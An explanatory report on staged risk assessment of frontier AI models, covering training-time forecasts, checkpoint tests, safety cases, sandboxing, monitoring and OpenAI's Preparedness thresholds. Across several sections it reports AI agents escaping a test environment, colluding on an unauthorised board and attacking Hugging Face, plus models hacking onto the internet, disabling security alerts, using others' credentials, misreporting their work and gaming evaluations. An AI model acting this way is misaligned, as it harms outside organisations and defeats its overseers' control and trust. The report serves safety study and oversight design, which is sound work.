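# Staged risk assessment and uncertainty reporting for frontier AI models

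## What is a staged risk assessment, and why is one test before release not enough?

A staged risk assessment is a series of assessments of one AI model, each tied to a decision about training, using or releasing it. Developers apply it to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. At each stage, the developer gathers evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, judges how much harm the next step could cause, and then proceeds, adds protections, restricts access or stops. The stages run from planning a training run to the months after release.

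The obvious alternative to a staged assessment is to test the finished model once, shortly before launch. This has the one real advantage that testers examine the same version customers get, but it also has weaknesses that come from how developers build and use these models.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

Development begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text, and often images and other data, from an enormous collection. An assessment before pretraining can help the developer decide whether to train the model at all, how large to make it, which data to use and what security to put in place. No model exists yet, so everything is still reversible, but there is also nothing to test, and the developer has to reason from related models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing earlier and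 smaller models and using the results to forecast how the planned model would score. If the forecast looks bad, the developer can delay the run, change the data or the method, or train a smaller model.

During the training run, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluators can test each one. The results help the developer decide whether to continue, adjust or pause training, or return to an earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint cannot reverse a theft, however, because a model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices prepared for an international summit that November, therefore warned that some models may be dangerous to possess even if nobody deploys them.

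Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so a model in training acts on computers as well as producing text. An assessment at this point helps the developer decide which tools and networks to allow in the training environment. Discarding a badly trained checkpoint does not undo actions that have already reached somebody else's server. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it should for now train frontier models without live internet access, partly because of the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

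Internal deployment is the use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems for practical work. The developer has to decide who may use the model and what it may access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same OpenAI post, employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. The developer can revoke that access quickly, but it is harder to recover a leaked secret or find a subtle security flaw that a coding assistant wrote into the company's software months earlier.

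External deployment makes the model available to people or organisations outside the developer. At this stage, an assessment informs whether to release the model, to whom and with which protections. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can later restrict or end access, but it cannot retrieve what users have already obtained. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model, and users may be able to remove its protections. The UK government therefore concluded that small or reversible deployments should come before large or irreversible ones.

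After release, developers fine-tune their models (train them further on narrower data) and connect them to new tools. Each update may make the last assessment out of date, in which case the developer can normally restore the previous version. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training, as a percentage of the original, or by the improvement on key benchmarks. Large changes would then go through the whole assessment process again.

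### Risk, capability and the other basic terms

The EU's AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the Act, relies on this definition. For a model that may help with cyberattacks, severity might be the harm from shutting down a hospital network for a week. Probability depends on how many people would try such an attack, how much the model would help them and how well the defenders respond.

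If an attack of one kind has probability *p* in a given year and would cause damage *D*, its expected harm that year is *p* × *D*. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $50 billion in damage and an even chance of $100 million both give an expected harm of $50 million a year. Few people would consider the two risks equivalent, which is a good reason to state probability and severity separately.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone pushes it, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, writing code to exploit the flaw and avoiding detection afterwards. *Propensity* is what the model tends to do without being pushed. A model with a bad propensity, told to speed up a slow server, might break into a neighbouring machine to do so. A criminal who misuses the model needs only its capability, but harm from the model's own conduct requires both. As a cautious rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues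 proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues ends its developer did not intend. Deploying such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour.

A model may score low on a hacking test because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* means bringing out a model's full abilities through better prompts, tools, more computation per question or further training. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance, so any earlier assessment would have understated what it could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code's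 expectation that elicitation should match both the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which people will use the model. An evaluator who spends an afternoon with a basic chat window does not meet that standard if the plausible attacker is a criminal group with its own software.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one that, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in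 many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, including training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access, isolating it from networks and securing its weights. *Inherent risk* is the risk without safeguards, and *residual risk* is what remains with them in place. If the example model will write an attack for anyone who asks, its inherent risk may be high, but refusal training, filters and identity checks might make its residual risk much lower. The UK government advised developers to reassess residual risk once the safeguards are in place, because measures agreed beforehand may prove insufficient. It also mentioned a standard from other industries, under which a developer accepts a risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable". Inherent risk stays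 relevant even for a well-protected product, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the example, the developer might argue that the model can write working attacks but only vetted customers can reach that ability, that tests show the filters stop nearly everyone else, and that monitoring catches the rest before serious damage occurs. Each step needs its own evidence, and a sceptical reader can challenge any of them. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI treats the format as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the same rigour is hard to achieve because each level of capability brings new and unexpected complexity.

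### Why several assessments

One reason is that **the model changes between tests**, and a result describes one version under one set of conditions. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked over several months with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Testing only the final version would probably have revealed little about the earlier ones. If on launch day the example model refuses every request for help with an attack, that is weak evidence about the version that existed before refusal training. A thief would prefer that earlier version, which was stored on the company's servers.

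A newer version of a model can behave worse than its predecessor. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and continued tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. An assessment of GPT-6 Astra would have made GPT-6.1 look better behaved than it was, and the poor results for GPT-6.1 will not establish how a retrained model behaves.

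**Harm can also occur before release**, and a pre-release test comes too late to prevent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Developers have been slow to address these risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer answered that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Those tests could still inform the release, but the company's staff were already using the model widely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies its systemic-risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that result from circumventing oversight.

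The remaining reason is that **some evidence does not exist until later**. Forecasts from small models can miss abilities that appear only at greater scale. Laboratory tests can miss uses that people invent after release, and the UK government observed that developers often learn a system's capabilities and limits only after millions of people have used it. An assessment can also change before release, as it did for Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI thought the model might reach its Critical cyber threshold and paused internal work on it until that work met stricter security controls. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With only one assessment, in August, OpenAI would have had to treat an uncertain result as final, while waiting until September would have left the model under the older controls in the meantime.

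Staged assessment can delay releases, and OpenAI admits that its own requirements do. Shevlane and colleagues raised another problem in 2023. A developer that discards every version that fails its tests, and retrains until one passes, is selecting for models that pass. Over time, this could favour training methods that produce models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. More stages mean more rounds of selection. The paper suggests that developers and auditors keep some tests private and distinct from the training tasks, which helps, although the developer still responds to the results. The delay seems easier to address, because the European Commission's code lets developers run lighter checks between full assessments and reuse work that still applies. Neither problem is a good argument for testing only once, but both are reasons to be careful about how much confidence to place in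 a long series of passes.

### Where the idea came from

Staged assessment of AI borrows from industries that have long tested products before sale, but its present form dates from 2023. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and independent institutes published a plan that linked evaluations to separate decisions about training and deployment, followed by continuous review. They also noted briefly that internal use of highly capable models could need testing.

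In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined levels of dangerous capability, attached safeguards to each, and called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. The British catalogue, published in October, recommended evaluation before, during and after training and after deployment. It also recommended that developers prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. The government stressed that these practices were optional.

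At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The EU code of 2025 linked this approach to binding law. OpenAI's scheme of November 2026 divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

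The table divides the same path a little more finely.

| Stage | Decision | Typical evidence | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether to train, at what size, on which data, under what security | Tests of earlier and smaller models; forecasts; data audits | Some abilities appear only at greater scale |
| During training | Continue, adjust, pause or return to an earlier checkpoint; which tools and networks to allow | Tests of checkpoints; attempts to break containment; monitoring of reasoning and actions | The model is still changing, and quick tests may understate its abilities |
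| Before internal deployment | Which staff and systems may use it, with what access | Capability and propensity tests; trials of monitoring and access controls | Behaviour in real work may differ from behaviour in tests |
| Before external deployment | Whether to release, to whom, with which safeguards, and how reversibly | Thorough elicitation; outside evaluation; attacks on the safeguards; a safety case | Users may find methods and uses that no tester tried |
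| After release and at each update | Keep, tighten, restrict or withdraw; whether the last assessment still holds | Monitoring; incident reports; repeated tests; comparison with the previous version | Some misuse goes undetected, and new tools alter what the model can do |

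## What has to be shown before and during a training run?

Before a training run starts, any claim a developer makes about the new model is a forecast. Developers need this forecast early because isolated computing clusters and better security take weeks or months to build. Once the run is under way, tests of real checkpoints gradually replace the forecast. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation, developers also have good reason to show that training and testing will not themselves cause harm.

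### Forecasting a model that does not exist

The best-established forecasts concern a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In many experiments, loss has fallen along a smooth curve as developers increased computing power (compute, for short). Researchers call such curves scaling laws, and a common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of small models. With the constants in hand, a developer can estimate the loss of a model with a hundred times more compute before paying to train it.

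It is hard to predict a dangerous ability from a model's loss, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and the ability to break into a computer network depends on a small part of it. Long tasks make prediction harder, because a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and every one has to succeed. A model that completes each step with probability 0.90 finishes the attack about 0.5% of the time (0.90^50 ≈ 0.005), while a model that completes each step with probability 0.99 finishes about 60% of the time. An evaluator who gave the weaker model 20 attempts would see 20 failures about nine times out of ten, and could not then distinguish it from a model with no chance of finishing.

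Real attacks are more complicated, since a model can often retry a step, but the example shows how smooth progress can produce an apparently sudden ability. Evaluators can partly address this by scoring each step separately, because progress on individual steps is visible long before the whole attack works. But they have to know the steps, and a stronger model may find a route they didn't list.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what a model gains later. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, as one basis for industry-wide capability limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch's coverage. A developer could therefore predict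 its next model's loss almost exactly and still be surprised by what the model does after reinforcement learning, when it has tools and several hours to work.

The European Commission's code asks developers who sign it to forecast dates instead of scores. Under Measure 1.1, they divide systemic risks into tiers of severity and estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other developers. They must justify the estimate, state its assumptions and uncertainties, and describe at a high level which safeguards each tier would require.

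The two requirements are most useful together. For example, a developer might estimate in November that it has a 10% chance of reaching the next cyber tier by March, 50% by July and 90% by the following January, assuming that compute grows as planned and nobody discovers a much better training method. The safeguards for that tier include an isolated cluster that takes five months to build. Even if the developer starts building immediately, the cluster won't be ready until April, so there is more than a 10% chance that a model will reach the tier first. If the developer had reported only its middle estimate, July, it would have appeared to have three months to spare.

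The code requires developers to carry out the full assessment process at least before they place a model on the market, but not before a training run begins. During development, they must do lighter checks at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as an amount of compute or a new stage of training. A developer could therefore comply by making a careful forecast and running a few automated tests, without fully judging whether the next run is acceptably safe.

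### What smaller runs and checkpoints can show

Before a large training run, a developer has to settle whether the training tasks reward cheating, whether the monitors notice a model that tries to leave its test environment, and whether the best existing model can get out. It can test many of these things on smaller models. Precise claims about the finished model's abilities are hard to defend before that model exists.

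Small runs are more useful for finding flaws than for ruling them out. If a small model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task, the large model could exploit the same flaw, and the developer can fix it. If the small model finds nothing, a more capable one still might.

Checkpoint tests examine the real model, though in an unfinished form. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. How often to test depends on how quickly an ability can appear. OpenAI's 2023 draft policy called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI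 Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra computing power. Before each test, evaluators would fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability, as a form of elicitation.

Anthropic's first policy used an interval of a fourfold increase in compute, which *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* criticised as potentially unsafe. The assessment cited research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less.

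Testing at every doubling guarantees at least two tests within any fivefold increase, while testing at every quadrupling guarantees only one. If an ability takes a threefold increase to emerge, a developer that tests at every quadrupling might go from a model that clearly lacks the ability to one that clearly has it without any warning. Testing at every doubling would guarantee at least one test during that increase. More frequent tests reduce this danger only if they cover the ability that is emerging.

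Factors other than compute also change a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. It reports that during limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A testing schedule based on compute alone would not necessarily have required new tests when the tasks became longer.

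According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's methods, the company now tracks signs of misaligned behaviour at every step of reinforcement learning, to catch new behaviours and the return of old ones. This closes the gaps between scheduled tests. The results need careful interpretation because, according to the same summary, OpenAI's newer and stronger models more often recognise that they are being evaluated. If bad behaviour in tests falls during training, the model may have improved, or it may have got better at recognising tests.

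Where an abrupt change in ability would be dangerous, results from a small run or the latest checkpoint are not enough to justify using only the minimum safeguards for the expected level of ability. The developer has to prepare for a model somewhat more capable than its forecast, and accept that some of this preparation will prove unnecessary.

### When the test itself caused harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of many agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In August METR published a brief independent investigation of their behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim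 was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was the organisation best placed to stop the agents responsible, but it established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably its own, according to its August technical report on the incident. Infosecurity Magazine has also reported that Anthropic's Claude escaped testing and breached three companies.

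Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm now that models can act on real computers. The risk is greatest in the best tests, because the tools and time that good elicitation requires also make an escape more dangerous. An evaluator who withholds them runs a safer test but learns less from it. A serious cyber evaluation now needs its own small risk assessment, covering what the model could reach if containment failed, who would be harmed and how soon somebody would notice.

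The people harmed may have no connection to the developer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports a legal duty to notify them promptly in writing. The duty would apply when a model under development or evaluation circumvents another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Notice would help victims respond, but it would not make the developer detect the incident sooner.

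OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system to check whether the system would have caught them in time, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had originally breached Hugging Face. That would give a person ample time to stop the run. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the system on the same incident it had been built to prevent, so the result is much weaker evidence about escapes that take a different form or cause damage within minutes.

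### Runs that developers paused, held back or delayed

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then examined the affected work case by case before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's statement of 18 August, announced two larger decisions.

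OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it hardened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

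The held run is a good example of assessment before training, because OpenAI waited for evidence from smaller runs before making a decision about a large one. However, outsiders cannot tell what that evidence had to show, because the August statement does not specify any result that would have kept the run on hold. The run restarted only ten days later. The smaller runs may have been thoroughly reassuring, or OpenAI may have set a low standard. A threshold published in advance would have let outsiders tell which.

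Besides the Hugging Face incident, the statement gives Astra's possible Critical rating as a reason for slowing down. When OpenAI raised that possibility on 7 August, much of its research infrastructure did not yet meet the standard it wanted for such a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the requirements. A forecast of the next tier might reduce this kind of delay if the developer used it to start building safeguards earlier.

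A developer can also rewind training to an earlier checkpoint. thezvi notes that, according to Anthropic's risk report, the company had to do this with its Mythos model because of a serious alignment mistake. Rewinding wastes the compute used since that checkpoint, so developers who save checkpoints often and test them promptly lose less. thezvi gives OpenAI credit for its caution but warns against reading it as an extended commitment to pausing frontier development. In his view, a company has to be willing to act when that takes little sacrifice before anyone can expect it to act when the sacrifice is large.

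Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, before there was any new model to misbehave. InfoCom reports Anthropic's statement that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the decision rested on a forecast, unfinished safeguards or something else. A delay before pretraining has a clear advantage over a later pause because there are no new weights to steal during the delay.

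### OpenAI's guidelines for a training safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on 28 September, sets out what OpenAI thinks a developer should document before a frontier reinforcement learning run. It proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any such run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express points out that they do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. They also begin at reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to the decision to pretrain a model.

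*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's itemised account for a Chinese financial news site, says OpenAI wants agents to find and repair defective training environments, people to review the datasets as well, and developers to adjust the graders that score the model's work. OpenAI's aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. As evidence, a developer can report how many environments it reviewed, how many had exploitable flaws and how often models in previous runs had found them.

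Alignment is harder to measure. OpenAI's list, as thezvi outlines it, includes separate alignment tests, backtesting, worst-case stress tests and tracking whether the model recognises or games its evaluations. The Indian Express adds that developers should set specific blocking thresholds for test recognition. This threshold is one of the more useful items because the other alignment results are hard to interpret if the model recognises most of its tests, and setting the threshold in advance prevents the team from dismissing the problem.

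OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If a grader penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, training might teach the model to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Developers therefore have to leave some plainly bad reasoning uncorrected and deal with its causes in other ways.

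To contain models, OpenAI asks developers to secure both the sandbox, the restricted environment where the model runs, and the infrastructure around it. After a safety analysis, developers should use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack these systems repeatedly. They should also attack every service the model could reach during training, even a stored copy of web pages. Agents' transcripts should be kept in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

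The monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the real violations. A monitor can reach high recall by flagging too much, which produces many false alarms and tires staff, so a developer that reports only recall leaves out relevant evidence about false alarms. Under its August arrangement, OpenAI expected its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they could not conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is an improvement because the pause works even when no staff are available to respond.

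The operational part is mostly about who can challenge or stop the run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

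Only senior managers of the company that wants the model hold vetoes. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not depend on one level of management. The dissent report may matter more in practice, because it records a specific objection before the run, and a leader who approves the run anyway has to do so knowing about it.

A safety case can also become invalid during a run. The guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs at once if someone discovers, for example, a new security flaw. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* mentions data generation and grading as examples. If a misaligned model has been grading a second model's work, stopping the first does not repair the second, so the developer needs to know that the second also needs repair.

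For serious incidents, OpenAI wants researchers to find the cause by experiment. In an ablation, they remove one element of the training and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. In a resampling experiment, they rerun the model many times from the same point and count how often the behaviour recurs. Staff get regular updates and can apply to see original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its conclusions and corrective measures once the investigation ends. thezvi objects that attempts should count as incidents even if the safeguards stop them or the model gives up. He is right that near misses are valuable evidence, because they show what a model tends to do before anyone is hurt. A developer that investigates only successful escapes will learn mostly about weaknesses in its safeguards.

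OpenAI says it is already putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them. A full safety case remains an aspiration, partly because each level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case normally concerns deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Making one during training is harder because the model changes at every step, so an argument about an earlier version may not apply to a later one.

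Rare failures are the hardest obstacle to overcome. The speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, doubts that anyone can rule out cases in which an unusual context makes a model behave abnormally. If this happens once in a million attempts, a run with ten million attempts would produce about ten such cases, and one might be enough to do damage. An argument that relies on containing the model avoids this problem in principle, but according to the same talk, no frontier developer has all the infrastructure needed to make that argument compelling. thezvi also doubts that the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he considers it far better than existing practice.

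The guidelines are most useful for finding specific faults before a run and limiting the damage from any that are missed. They offer much less support for the claim that a run is safe overall.

### Why isolation and monitoring come first in training

OpenAI's scheme of November 2026 relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring in the research stage, when models are still being trained and tested. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain wider access during deployment.

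Training is supposed to produce alignment, so a developer cannot assume it while training is still going on. Evidence of good behaviour also comes from a particular checkpoint, and further reinforcement learning can undo that behaviour. Network isolation works the same way whether or not the model is aligned. It is also least disruptive at this stage, because a model in training has no customers who need it to do things like read their email.

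How well isolation works does depend on the model's abilities, however, which is the lesson OpenAI draws from Hugging Face. It has restructured its research systems in layers. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the entire cluster off from the internet. If three layers each failed once in a hundred attempts, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But if a model is very good at finding security flaws, the failures are related, because the same skill helps it through every layer. The chance of all three failing together could then be far higher than one in a million, and the developer would have no simple way to calculate it.

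Monitoring helps because it can still work when containment fails. OpenAI's system begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which examine the available reasoning, the tool actions and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models it monitors, a substantial amount that shows how reluctant the company is to rely on containment alone. Even so, a model in training obtained limited internet access in September, after the restructuring had begun, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for a second time.

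How well monitoring works depends partly on the model being monitored. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out, so OpenAI measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. If monitorability falls during a run, an unchanged monitor gives less protection, and the developer needs to re-examine the assumptions behind the safety case.

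OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. This is a much tougher test than an annual visit from human consultants. But it is limited by the attackers' abilities, and a large run may produce a model stronger than any of them. The September guidelines recommend using new checkpoints from the run itself as attackers, which keeps them closer in ability to the model that the barriers have to contain.

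## What has to be shown before a model is used inside the company or released?

After training, the developer must decide whether its own staff may use the model for practical work and whether to offer it to anyone else. OpenAI's scheme of November 2026 requires a safety review before each step. Both reviews assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access, but the results can differ because the users, tools and likely harms change.

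### Internal and external deployment compared

| | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Employees and the company's own automated systems | Customers and other organisations, including some who hide their purpose |
| Tools | More of the internet, Slack, the company's code and infrastructure | Whatever the customer connects, such as a coding agent on the customer's own computer |
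| Harms that become possible | Leaked secrets, sabotaged code or research, misuse by insiders, attacks on outsiders | Misuse on a large scale, damage to customers' files and systems, failures on tasks that no employee tried |
| Evidence needed | Tests of behaviour with realistic access; working monitors; limits on who can use unprotected versions | All of that, plus thorough tests of dangerous abilities and of the safeguards against hostile users |

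Employees are fewer and better known than customers, but they can connect a model to systems that no customer could reach. IT之家 reports that during internal use, OpenAI watches especially for models that get around security restrictions, take data out of the company or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. All of this can happen without a malicious person involved. For example, an assistant that can read Slack and reach the internet might ask for help on a public forum and paste in an error log that contains a password. Even a model that refuses every harmful request could do this, because no one has to make a harmful request for it to happen.

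Malicious people are still a concern. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the protections of the public product. An employee or an outsider who broke into the company could misuse such a version. Before approving internal use, a developer therefore has to show who can reach the unprotected versions as well as how the protected one behaves.

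The best-documented case of a company reversing an internal approval involves OpenAI's long-running model, whose failures the company's existing tests had missed. According to Transformer, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused staff access, then built new tests from the failures, on the principle that a test should resemble real work in content and length. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

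Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started logging into other machines under its user's account. It also tried, without good reason, to enter machines that belonged to other employees, but failed. The damage was slight, but I would not rely on the low-severity rating alone, because the same behavior could be much more serious in a model with wider access.

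Internal use also produces evidence for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and so disabled security alerts. Few testers would have thought to test for this. But OpenAI's researchers give models different work than most customers do, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next.

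OpenAI partly fills these gaps with auditor agents, which repeatedly vary a model's tasks and surroundings to find bad behaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors look for the worst cases, their findings show that a failure is possible but not how often customers would encounter it.

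### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases decisions about internal use and release on what a model can do. The framework tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

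In self-improvement, for example, a High model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, by the standards of 2024. A Critical model can carry out AI research without people. One sign of this would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

Critical models need safeguards even during development. For High models, the requirements vary by category:

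- For a High biological or chemical model, OpenAI requires strong security, and protection against misuse before external deployment.
- For a High cyber model, it also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.
- For a High self-improvement model, the only specific requirement is strong security.

The extra cyber requirement makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems might also get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI could then no longer track any other risk. The self-improvement requirement looks weak by comparison, since most of the effects of automated research would happen inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further requirement for High models that can carry out long attacks without direction.

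Before a deployment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report identifies each way severe harm could happen, the measures against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. On misuse, staff can argue that the model robustly refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch misusers in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. On misalignment, they can argue that the model cannot do the harm alone, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight or has no means of acting. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards or propose different conditions, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

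If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but for most of them, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had complied.

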